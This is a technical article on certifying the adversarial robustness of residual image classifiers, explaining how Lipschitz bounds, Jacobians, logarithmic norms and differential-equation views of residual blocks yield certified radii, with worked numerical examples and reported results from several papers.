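# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of residual networks with Lipschitz and Jacobian bounds

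## How a Lipschitz bound becomes a certified radius

A classifier is adversarially robust if small changes to its input do not change its prediction, even when someone chooses those changes to do the most harm. One way to prove that a neural network is robust is to bound its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its outputs can change as its input changes. If the outputs cannot change quickly and the top class scores well above the others, no small change to the input can make another class score higher. The proof gives a certified radius, which is a perturbation size below which the prediction at that input cannot change. Once the bound is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network. For most networks the radius is far too small to be useful, and much of the research since 2017 has tried to increase it.

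### Perturbations, norms and networks

A neural network classifier takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of d pixel values, and computes a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the input that flips the prediction. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues (2013) treated the search for such a change as an optimisation problem and used it to evade support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, using altered pictures that looked identical to the originals. As a first explanation, they bounded how much each layer could amplify a disturbance and found that the bounds were very large. Random noise of the same size rarely flips the prediction,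 but an attacker can find the most damaging direction with little computation.

Whether δ is small depends on how it is measured. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ2 limit lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many, while an ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel value change by the full amount at once. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. An ℓ2 limit of 36/255 therefore allows a change of 36 steps in one value, or about two thirds of a step in every value.

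A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which computes x + φ(x), where x is the block's input and φ is a learned function called its branch. The derivation of the certificate works for any network. The residual structure affects only the size of the Lipschitz constant in the formula.

Natural training is ordinary training on unperturbed examples, with no constraint or penalty aimed at robustness. Adversarial training uses perturbed examples instead. It solves a min–max problem, seeking the weights that minimise the worst loss in a small ball around each training example. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a network of realistic size, so in practice an attack searches the ball for a point with high loss. The loss at that point is at most the true maximum, so a low training loss shows that this attack failed, but not that a better one would also fail.

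A network is robust at an input if no perturbation up to a stated size changes its prediction there. It is certifiable if some computation on the network can prove this. Brau and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other. An adversarially trained network may resist every known attack without there being any way to prove that it is robust. A linear classifier is certifiable at every input because a closed formula gives the distance to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

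Exact methods can verify networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, but the problem is NP-complete, so these methods do not scale to large networks. Lipschitz certification is faster, but the radius it certifies may be much smaller than the true one. Its guarantee is deterministic, unlike that of randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the network's predictions for noisy copies of the input.

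### The Lipschitz constant and the Jacobian

Write F for the function that maps an input to its vector of scores. F is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖  for all x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. Any larger number is an upper bound, which still gives a valid certified radius, but a smaller one. The constant depends on the norm, which is ℓ2 below unless stated otherwise. The condition applies to the scores and not to the predicted class, which jumps at a decision boundary and so cannot be Lipschitz. It does not need to cover the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

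The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the scores with respect to the inputs at x. For a very small δ, F(x + δ) is close to F(x) + J(x)δ. The spectral norm ‖J(x)‖ is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. It is therefore also the largest factor by which F can amplify an infinitesimal perturbation at x.

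On a convex domain, one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest value of ‖J(x)‖ over the domain (strictly, the supremum). To see why, take two points and move from x to x′ along the segment. The total change in the scores adds up the effects of all the Jacobians on the way:

F(x′) − F(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(x′ − x)) (x′ − x) dt.

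If no Jacobian in the domain has a norm above M, the right-hand side has length at most M·‖x′ − x‖, so L is at most M. Conversely, at any point x, a short enough step in the direction that J(x) stretches most changes the scores by almost ‖J(x)‖ times the length of the step. L therefore cannot be smaller than ‖J(x)‖ at any point, so it equals the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over the domain.

Convexity matters because the line segment between two inputs must stay where the bound on the Jacobian holds. On a C-shaped domain, a function can have a small gradient everywhere and still take very different values at the two tips, which almost touch. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a box, which is convex, so they avoid this problem. ReLU networks have kinks where no derivative exists. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) handle these in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* with Clarke's generalised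 gradient, which is built from the limits of gradients at nearby smooth points.

A linear layer Wx + b has the Jacobian W at every input, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W. For a whole network, it is infeasible to search every input for the largest Jacobian norm, so the usual substitute is the product bound, which multiplies the bounds for each layer or block.

### From margin to radius

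The margin at x is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derives a certificate from this margin in a few lines.

Suppose the network predicts class c at x, and let j be any other class. A perturbation δ lowers the score of c by some amount a and raises the score of j by some amount b, so the lead of c over j shrinks by a + b. The Lipschitz condition limits how far the whole score vector can move, and a and b are two components of that movement:

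√(a² + b²) ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

Under this limit the sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, each being L·‖δ‖/√2, and then it comes to √2·L·‖δ‖. Movement in the scores of other classes only uses up part of the allowance. The lead over every rival class thus shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, and class c stays ahead as long as the margin is larger than that. Solving for the size of the perturbation gives

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

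No smaller perturbation can change the prediction. At exactly this distance the argument still allows a tie.

The factor multiplying L depends on the norm. Luo and colleagues prove that it is 2^(1 − 1/p) for the ℓp norm, which gives √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞, where L must refer to the same norm. A factor of 2 means that the score of c can fall by L·‖δ‖ while the score of j rises by L·‖δ‖. This is possible under ℓ∞ because the ℓ∞ norm of the score change does not grow when a second score moves as well. Under ℓ2, the score vector would have moved further than the Lipschitz condition permits. With two classes and a single score f whose sign decides between them, there is no factor and the radius is |f(x)|/L.

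The numbers are easiest to read for a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that L cannot exceed 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results on CIFAR-10 at the three customary radii, 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. On ImageNet, whose images are much larger, it uses 36/255 and 1, and the second of these is common in work on randomised smoothing. The table gives the margin that each radius requires, and its last column shows how much every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image would change if an attacker spread a perturbation of that size evenly.

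| Radius ε (ℓ2) | Decimal | Margin needed, L = 1 | Margin needed, L = 100 | Even spread on CIFAR-10, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.65 |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.40 | 40 | 1.3 |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.60 | 60 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.41 | 141 | 4.6 |

An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ∞ perturbations, but only small ones. Changing each of d values by at most r gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most r√d, so an ℓ2 radius covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to that radius divided by √d. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median ℓ2 radius of 1.02 on images of 28×28 pixels, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036. Kolter and Wong had already certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples on the same network design, using a method that worked in ℓ∞ directly but required more computation.

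A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every margin ten times larger. The softmax probabilities also move towards 0 and 1, so the network looks much more confident. But L grows tenfold too, so the certified radius does not change. Margins are comparable between 1-Lipschitz networks, though not between ordinary ones, because fixing L at 1 rules out this rescaling.

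Brau and colleagues plot an example in which an unconstrained ResNet-56 (a residual network with 56 layers) starts with a margin of 10.2 at a CIFAR-10 image and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. At the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, about a thirtieth as large, but that margin certifies a larger radius of about 0.24.

The same figures give a lower bound on the ResNet's Lipschitz constant, L. The lead falls by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, an average rate of about 146, so L must be at least 146/√2, or roughly 103. No method of bounding L could certify this image at 36/255, because an adversarial input exists at half that distance.

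### A sharper version from the last layer

The factor √2·L treats all pairs of classes alike. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, and its weights allow a finer calculation. Write F(x) = W·g(x) + b, where g is everything before the last layer and L_g is a bound on its Lipschitz constant. Let w_c and w_j be the rows of W that produce the scores of classes c and j. The lead of c over j is then

F_c(x) − F_j(x) = (w_c − w_j) · g(x) + (b_c − b_j).

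The biases do not depend on the input, so this lead changes at a rate of at most ‖w_c − w_j‖·L_g. The certified radius becomes the smallest value, over all rival classes j, of

[F_c(x) − F_j(x)] / (‖w_c − w_j‖ · L_g).

Tsuzuku and colleagues gave this formula alongside the simpler one and used it in their experiments. It gives a radius at least as large when L in the simpler formula is the product of L_g and the spectral norm of W, because ‖w_c − w_j‖ cannot exceed √2 times that spectral norm. The two radii are equal when the rows of W are perpendicular and of length 1. The gain is largest for classes whose weight vectors point in similar directions, because their difference is then short.

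With this version, the runner-up does not always determine the radius. Suppose L_g is 1 and the predicted class scores 5.0, the second class 4.0 and the third 3.5. If the weight differences for the second and third classes have lengths 0.5 and 1.5, the second class could match the predicted class's score only at a distance of 1.0/0.5 = 2.0, while the third might match it at 1.5/1.5 = 1.0. An implementation therefore has to check every class other than the predicted one.

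Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses this pairwise form of the test, which certifies x at radius ε if the lead over each class j exceeds ε times a Lipschitz bound for that score difference. Murray calls a certifier sound if it certifies only robust inputs, and shows that a certifier whose soundness proof assumes exact real arithmetic can be unsound when the network rounds its numbers.

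Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, encountered a version of the multiply-by-ten problem. They built networks in which g is 1-Lipschitz but the last layer's weight matrix W is unconstrained. Training often produced long rows in W, which increased ‖w_c − w_j‖ and shrank the certificates. They fixed this by rescaling each row to length 1 while leaving its direction free. Earlier designs had also forced the rows to be perpendicular, so changing the direction of one class's row meant changing the others, which is inconvenient with a hundred classes.

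### Why the Jacobian at the input proves nothing

Computing the Jacobian at one input takes little compute, but substituting ‖J(x)‖ for L does not give a certificate. For example, let h(t) be the lead of the predicted class in a two-class network with a single input value t. Suppose h(t) is 1 up to t = 0.1, then falls with slope 10 and reaches zero at t = 0.2. At the input t = 0, the slope is zero, so the formula would return an infinite radius, although the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.2.

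This is why Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that the size of the gradient at the input gives a false sense of security. A flat spot at the input also leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. If the attack fails for this reason even though adversarial inputs exist, the model shows gradient masking.

Sampling the gradient at more points does not certify a radius, because the largest gradient norm in a sample is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and dividing the margin by too small a number gives too large a radius. CLEVER, a method from 2018, samples gradient norms in a ball around the input and extrapolates to their maximum with extreme value theory. Luo and colleagues class the result as an estimate without a formal guarantee. Turning local information into a proof requires an upper bound that holds at every point the perturbation can reach, either on the Jacobian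 throughout a region or, in certificates that use curvature, on how fast the gradient can change.

### Local and global constants

The perturbation can only reach points near x, so the proof has no need of the steepest slope in the entire input space. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, built their certificate on this observation. Choose a ball of radius R around x. For each rival class j, let L_j(R) be the largest norm of the gradient of F_c − F_j anywhere in the ball; this is a local Lipschitz constant of the score difference. The segment from x to x + δ stays inside the ball if δ is no longer than R, and the integral argument from above then applies. The prediction holds up to

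min { R, min over j of [F_c(x) − F_j(x)] / L_j(R) }.

The argument works for any R, so one is free to pick the R that gives the largest result.

The cap at R is essential because the local bound holds only inside the ball. In the one-dimensional example, the function is flat within a ball of radius 0.05, so the ratio is infinite, but the certified radius is only 0.05. Enlarging the ball raises the cap until R reaches 0.1. Beyond that, the ball includes the slope of 10 and the ratio is 1/10, so the best certificate is 0.1, half the true distance. If the same function also has a sharp transition with slope 1,000 far away, near t = 5, the global constant becomes 1,000 and the global certificate shrinks to 0.001, although the function near the input has not changed.

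Hein and Andriushchenko argue against global constants because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, and a global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. Their theorem also covers other norms, with the gradient measured in the dual norm (ℓ1 when the perturbation is in ℓ∞). It can exclude points that are not valid images by taking the maximum only over the part of the ball within the allowed pixel range. The bound is exact for linear classifiers. For networks with one hidden layer, their local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. They say the computation required rises rapidly with more layers, which is a serious limitation for residual networks with dozens of layers.

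Tsuzuku and colleagues took the global route for that reason, and they measured what it costs. The relevant quantities form a chain:

margin / computed bound ≤ margin / global constant ≤ margin / local constant ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation.

(Each margin here has already been divided by the appropriate factor, such as √2.) On a small network without regularisation, they estimated that the first step loses a factor of 39.9, the second 1.13 and the third 1.82. Nearly all the slack came from the computed bound, and hardly any from using a global constant instead of a local one. The estimates are rough, because the team took both constants from the largest gradients a search could find, and the smallest perturbation from the DeepFool attack. They are consistent with Hein and Andriushchenko's factor of 8, which compares two computed bounds and so includes the looseness of the global bound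 as well as the difference between the constants.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give other reasons to use the global constant. It can be computed once, before any input arrives, whereas a local constant takes more computation and memory for each input. They also prove that if a classifier certifies a finite set of points using local constants, another classifier gives the same predictions on those points and certifies them using its global constant. Two points with different predictions, both certified at ε, must lie more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their ε-balls would share a point with two labels. One can therefore place a boundary midway between the differently labelled points and set the score equal to the distance from it. This score has the same slope everywhere, so its local and global constants are equal.

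The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but Leino and colleagues concede that training may not find it, and that the computed bound may be loose even if it does. The result removes a principled objection to global constants for someone designing a classifier, but it doesn't help someone evaluating an existing network. In that case, the local constant may be much smaller than the global one, and the only question is whether bounding the local constant is computationally feasible.

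### Stability, correctness and certified robust accuracy

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network mistakes a lorry for a ship by a large margin, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake throughout the ball. The calculation doesn't use the true label, which is also why one can run it on new inputs after deployment. A radius below ε doesn't prove that an adversarial input exists within ε, because the bound on L may be too loose to rule one out.

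Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius ε summarizes a whole network in one figure. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. Leino and colleagues, like Murray, call this verified robust accuracy, while Singla and colleagues call it provable robust accuracy.

For example, suppose a network with L = 1 classifies five test images. Four predictions are correct, with margins of 0.50, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, and one is wrong, with a margin of 0.70. Dividing by √2 gives radii of 0.35, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.07 for the correct predictions and 0.49 for the wrong one. Ordinary accuracy is 80%. CRA counts only correct predictions, so it excludes the wrong one even though its radius is the largest. At a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, three predictions qualify and CRA is 60%. At 72/255, or 0.282, only one qualifies and CRA is 20%.

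CRA at ε = 0 is ordinary accuracy, and it cannot rise as ε grows. It falls at different rates for different networks, so a ranking at one radius may not hold at another. In the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues compile, their larger LipNeXt model has an ordinary accuracy of 85.0% and a CRA of 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3% at the three customary radii. AOL, an older design, has an ordinary accuracy of 71.6% and a CRA of 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0%. LipNeXt's CRA is therefore 9.2 points higher than AOL's at 36/255 but 5.7 points lower at 108/255.

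CRA is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and truly robust. Accuracy under attack, the share still classified correctly after a stated attack, is an upper bound on that same share. A low CRA can therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the bound on L is loose, and the CRA alone doesn't show which.

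## When a stack of residual blocks is provably stable

The certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L, so a residual network can only have useful certificates if L stays small across dozens of blocks. The skip connection makes this difficult. In a plain network, scaling every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 keeps the product at 1 at any depth. Scaling every branch of a residual network to 1 does not keep the product at 1, because each block adds the branch's output to the block's unchanged input.

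### The 1 + K rule

Suppose the branch φ of a block has Lipschitz constant K. For any two inputs x and x′ to the block, the triangle inequality gives

‖x + φ(x) − x′ − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + K) · ‖x − x′‖.

The block's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 + K. Luo and colleagues prove the more general rule that the Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. The product bound for N such blocks is (1 + K)^N. Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023) stress in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* that this bound grows exponentially with depth however small K is, and that no better bound holds in the worst case.

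Many real networks apply a ReLU after the addition, which doesn't change the bound because ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. When a block changes the size of its representation, the shortcut is no longer an exact copy of the input. If the shortcut has Lipschitz constant s, the block's bound becomes s + K. The bound for the whole network is also multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the layers before and after the blocks.

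ResNet-110 has 54 blocks of two convolutional layers each, plus one layer at each end. The table shows the bound for its blocks at several values of K. The last column gives the radius that a margin of 10 would certify if all the other layers had constants of 1.

| K of each branch | Bound over 54 blocks | Radius certified by a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
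| 0.1 | 172 | 0.041 |
| 0.0436 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 0.0129 | 2 | 3.5 |

At K = 0.5, the certified radius is less than a millionth of one step in one pixel value. To keep the total below 10, K must stay below 10^(1/54) − 1, or about 0.044. Each branch can then change the difference between two inputs by at most about 4% of its length.

The blocks can share this budget unequally, as long as the sum of ln(1 + K) over all of them stays below ln 10, or 2.30. A single branch with K = 1 uses 0.69, or 30% of the budget, so K must average about 0.031 over the other 53.

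### Blocks as steps of a differential equation

A differential equation dx/dt = f(x) specifies how fast, and in which direction, a point at x moves. Euler's method approximates the path by taking short straight steps of size h:

x_{n+1} = x_n + h · f(x_n).

This is a residual block with the branch φ = h·f. The designers of residual networks wanted to make very deep networks trainable and did not have this correspondence in mind, as Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) point out in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*. But because of it, researchers can use a century of work on the stability of numerical methods to study these networks.

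If f now has Lipschitz constant K, the branch has constant hK, and N blocks amplify a perturbation by at most (1 + hK)^N. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Chu, Wei and Zhao, 2020) derives this bound by tracking the difference between a clean and a perturbed input through the blocks. Because 1 + y ≤ e^y, the bound is at most e^(KT), where T = Nh is the total time the steps cover. With K = 0.5 and T = 1, the amplification stays below 1.65 however many blocks there are. An ordinary ResNet-110 has 54 blocks with h = 1, so T = 54 and its bound is much larger.

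A smaller step h helps only if training does not make f larger to compensate. For a given network, halving h and doubling f leaves the branch, and therefore the bound, unchanged. Chu and colleagues' conclusion that the fixed step h = 1 is the main reason residual networks fail on adversarial inputs is therefore incomplete. They trained eleven 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with h from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰. Reducing h produced no obvious robustness, and at the smallest values the networks were hard to train. The test used large perturbations, of 0.1 to 0.5 in every pixel value, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

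### Taking direction into account

The 1 + K rule depends on the size of the branch's response but not its direction. The branches φ(x) = 0.5x and φ(x) = −0.5x both have K = 0.5, so the rule gives 1.5 for either block. The block with 0.5x stretches every difference by 1.5, but the block with −0.5x halves it. Over 54 blocks, the true factors are 3.2 × 10⁹ and 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, respectively.

A better bound has to measure whether the branch pushes two inputs apart or together. Let J be the Jacobian of f at some point, and let v be a vector of length 1 in the direction of a small perturbation. One Euler step turns v into v + hJv, which has the squared length

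‖v + hJv‖² = 1 + 2h (v · Jv) + h²‖Jv‖².

The middle term is positive if J pushes v further along its own direction and negative if J pushes back against it. Only the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, affects v · Jv, because the contributions of the antisymmetric part cancel. The largest value of v · Jv is therefore the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part. This number is the logarithmic norm of J, written μ. It can be negative, which makes it a norm in name only. Taking the largest value of each term gives

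‖I + hJ‖² ≤ 1 + 2hμ + h²‖J‖².

The logarithmic norm always lies between −‖J‖ and ‖J‖. At μ = ‖J‖ the right-hand side is (1 + h‖J‖)², which is the 1 + K rule again, and for any smaller μ the new bound is better. The step does not expand any perturbation if the right-hand side is at most 1, which for a positive step means

h ≤ −2μ/‖J‖².

Only a negative μ can guarantee that the step is non-expansive. If μ is positive, the step is expansive for every h > 0, because it stretches the corresponding eigenvector by at least 1 + hμ. If μ is zero, whether the step is expansive depends on the matrix.

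The analysis so far applies at a single point, but a proof requires upper bounds on both μ and ‖J‖ that hold throughout a convex region. An ordinary block has h = 1. If ‖J‖ is at most K throughout the region, the block does not expand distances there as long as μ is also at most −K²/2 throughout. For K = 0.5, that threshold is −0.125. The next table shows how the bound varies with μ at K = 0.5.

| Logarithmic norm μ | Bound for one block | Bound over 54 blocks |
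|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.25 | 1.32 | 3.6 × 10⁶ |
| 0 | 1.12 | 414 |
| −0.125 | 1.00 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 0.87 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Proving that μ is at most zero in every block reduces the bound by a factor of nearly eight million. It also allows K of about 0.30 per branch, instead of 0.044, for a total bound of 10. Lowering μ further also shrinks the margin, because the blocks pull images of different classes together by the same factor as they shrink perturbations. In the last row, that factor is at least 2,300.

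Over a total time T, the bound is at most exp(T(μ + hK²/2)), so the h² term adds hK²/2 to the growth rate. As h goes to zero, the bound becomes e^(μT), which Ehrhardt and colleagues derive directly from the differential equation. They call f non-expansive if μ is at most zero everywhere and contractive if μ stays below some negative number. They warn that contraction is restrictive. If f does not change over time, a contractive equation draws every starting point towards the same final state, so a classifier has to stop well before that happens.

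### A rotation and a shear

The field f(x, p) = (p, −x) moves points around circles. Its Jacobian is [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], whose symmetric part is zero, so μ = 0 and the exact solution preserves every distance. An Euler step follows the tangent to the circle and lands outside it. It stretches every vector by √(1 + h²), which equals the bound. At h = 1 the factor is √2 per step, so after 54 steps a perturbation has grown by a factor of 2²⁷, or about 130 million. Covering the same total time with 540 steps of size 0.1 reduces the growth to a factor of about 15, but needs ten times as many blocks.

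Deriving a network from a stable differential equation is thus not enough to make it stable. Euler's method is the simplest explicit Runge–Kutta method, meaning one that computes each step from values already known. More elaborate methods of this kind do not remove the problem. Sherry and colleagues cite the classical result that no explicit Runge–Kutta method preserves non-expansion for every non-expansive equation at every step size.

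The matrix J = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] fails in a different way. Both of its eigenvalues are −1, so every solution of dx/dt = Jx eventually decays to zero. But one Euler step with h = 1 multiplies by I + J = [[0, 10], [0, 0]], which sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0), a tenfold amplification. The eigenvalues describe long-run behavior and can miss large growth before the decay. The logarithmic norm μ shows this growth. It is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], which is 4, and a positive μ means expansion at any step size. The bound for this step is 10.5, while 1 + K gives 11.1.

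If the next block used the same matrix, the perturbation would vanish, because (I + J)² = 0. But each block has its own weights. If the next block uses the transpose of J, it sends (10, 0) to (0, 100). Alternating the two matrices amplifies the perturbation tenfold at every block, even though all their eigenvalues are −1. *Contractivity of Neural ODEs* (Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about differential equations that vary in time, where perturbations may never die out even if every eigenvalue has a negative real part at every moment.

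The logarithmic norm can also overestimate amplification. For the same matrix in continuous time, the true amplification after one unit of time is about 3.7, but the bound e^μ is 55. The step-size condition can likewise be too strict, because different directions may determine μ and ‖J‖. The matrix [[0, 0], [0, −1]] has μ = 0, so the condition allows no positive step, although Euler steps up to h = 2 are non-expansive. Sherry and colleagues use a condition that compares both terms in the same direction. In terms of the Jacobian, if v · Jv ≤ −ν‖Jv‖² for every v, steps up to h = 2ν are non-expansive, which gives the correct limit of 2 for this matrix. Residual blocks designed to be 1-Lipschitz, such as those in *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022), also rely on step-size limits.

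### Direction in trained networks

In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) computed the leading singular vectors of the branch Jacobians in residual networks with up to 16 blocks, trained on five image datasets. The input direction that produced a branch's largest response was close to the direction of that response, and these directions also agreed from one block to the next. The alignment was absent before training and in networks without skip connections. If every block stretches the same direction, the stretching compounds and 1 + K is accurate, whereas 1 + K would be far too high if the branches pointed in unrelated directions and their effects partly cancelled.

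On the training images, small residual branches limited how much perturbations grew. In a 16-block network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest singular value of the residual branch's Jacobian in block i was close to 1/i after the first five blocks. If that held from the first block on, with perfect alignment, the total amplification would be (1 + 1/1)(1 + 1/2)···(1 + 1/N) = N + 1, so 54 blocks would amplify a perturbation only 55-fold.

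But Li and Papyan report that the growth became exponential when they evaluated the Jacobians on the boundary between classes. A tight certificate reaches almost to that boundary, so Jacobians measured at the training images underestimate the growth that the certificate must account for. Their networks were small and had strong weight decay, which they say strengthens the alignment, so the effect may be weaker in standard networks.

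### Controlling the logarithmic norm

Since natural training does not produce favourable directions, some researchers impose them. Most of this work uses neural differential equations, in which a small network defines f and a numerical solver follows the path from the input to the output. Guglielmi and colleagues study f(x) = ρ(Ax + b), where ρ is an activation function and the weights A and b stay the same throughout. Its Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes. If these slopes lie between m and 1, a guarantee for every input requires finding the largest value of μ(DA) over all such D.

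A negative μ(A) does not guarantee contraction, because the activation slopes in D can make μ(DA) positive. For example, A = [[−1, −3], [3, −1]] has μ = −1, but if the first activation has slope 1 and the second has slope 0.1, DA becomes [[−1, −3], [0.3, −0.1]] and μ rises to 0.87. The entries −3 and 3 cancel in the symmetric part of A, but scaling the 3 down to 0.3 leaves most of the −3 uncancelled.

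Guglielmi and colleagues find the worst D by numerical optimisation after every training step. If the worst μ is positive, they subtract a small multiple of the identity matrix from A until it is not. Their test network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has a linear layer that reduces each image to 64 numbers, a differential equation solved in 20 Euler steps, and a linear classifier. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which in a single step changes every pixel value by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. With a change of 0.06, the ordinary version classified 34.3% of test images correctly and the stabilised version 57.7%. Stabilisation lowered accuracy on clean images only from 97.1% to 96.8%.

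They also varied the Euler step of the stabilised network between 0.01 and 0.33. Theory suggests that contraction breaks down when the steps are too long. The largest step lowered clean accuracy to 94.7% but gave the highest accuracy under the strongest attack, 63.5%. Accuracy under this attack therefore does not show where the provable guarantee ends.

*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirement. They argue that strict contraction reduces accuracy too much and that a moderate amplification above 1 is a better compromise, although standard training does not generally achieve even that. After training a network normally, they compute the smallest change to A that brings the worst logarithmic norm down to a chosen target δ. They then freeze the new A and retrain the other layers, which roughly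 doubles the training time. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under the largest FGSM change they tried on each dataset.

| Dataset | Change per pixel value | Clean: ordinary | Clean: stabilised | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 6.2% | 46.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.06 | 88.2% | 88.4% | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 74.6% | 76.2% | 32.1% | 47.3% |
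| SVHN | 0.012 | 91.7% | 92.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

The gains are large, with no loss of clean accuracy, but they are weak evidence of robustness. Both groups of experiments rely on single-step attacks, and a stronger attack could lower all the accuracies measured under attack. The perturbation on CIFAR-10 is also small, about 1.5/255. De Marinis and colleagues chose δ separately for each attack size by cross-validation, so the results for one dataset may come from several differently tuned networks, whereas a real defender would not know the attack size in advance.

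The baselines also vary widely. Under FGSM at 0.06 on MNIST, the ordinary network scored 34.3% in the 2024 experiments and 49.5% in the 2025 ones. A network with f(x) = −Aᵀρ(Ax + b), which is non-expansive by design, scored 35.7% in 2024 and 74.5% in 2025. It barely beat the ordinary network in 2024, even though its differential equation cannot amplify perturbations. The layers around the equation are probably a large part of the reason.

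Choosing δ controls only one factor of the Lipschitz bound for the whole network. De Marinis and colleagues fix the last layer's norm at 1 and bound the MNIST network's Lipschitz constant by e^δ·‖A₁‖, where A₁ is the first layer. For CIFAR-10, the bound is e^δ times the product of three convolutional layers' norms, which keep their values from ordinary training. De Marinis and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified accuracy.

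These results use the Euclidean logarithmic norm, while FGSM perturbations are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ logarithmic norm is the maximum, over the rows of J, of the diagonal entry plus the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. The rotation field has a logarithmic norm of 0 in the Euclidean norm but 1 in ℓ∞, so whether an equation expands distances depends on the norm. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for non-expansion in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, and a way to build neural differential equations that satisfy it for any choice of parameters.

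### Numerical stability is a weaker property

Engineers also call a deep network stable if its internal values and training gradients do not overflow (exceed the largest number the computer can represent). *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) certifies this property from a network's design, before training. Its certificates use the same mathematics as a Lipschitz bound but guarantee something much weaker.

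Two exponents describe each residual branch f. The growth exponent q limits the size of the output, through ‖f(x)‖ ≤ c‖x‖^q + b. The sensitivity exponent σ limits the Jacobian, which may grow at most in proportion to R^σ over inputs of length up to R. The bound on the internal values grows polynomially with depth when q < 1, exponentially when q = 1, and doubly exponentially when q > 1, in which case even a few blocks may overflow.

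The exponents of a branch can be calculated from those of its parts using simple rules. A branch made of linear layers and ReLUs with bounded weights has q = 1 and σ = 0. Self-attention, the central operation of transformers, has q = 1 and σ = 2 if its input is not normalised. With all constants set to 1 and standard 32-bit numbers, which go up to 3.4 × 10³⁸, Gu and colleagues certify 127 blocks for the linear and ReLU branch and 7 for self-attention.

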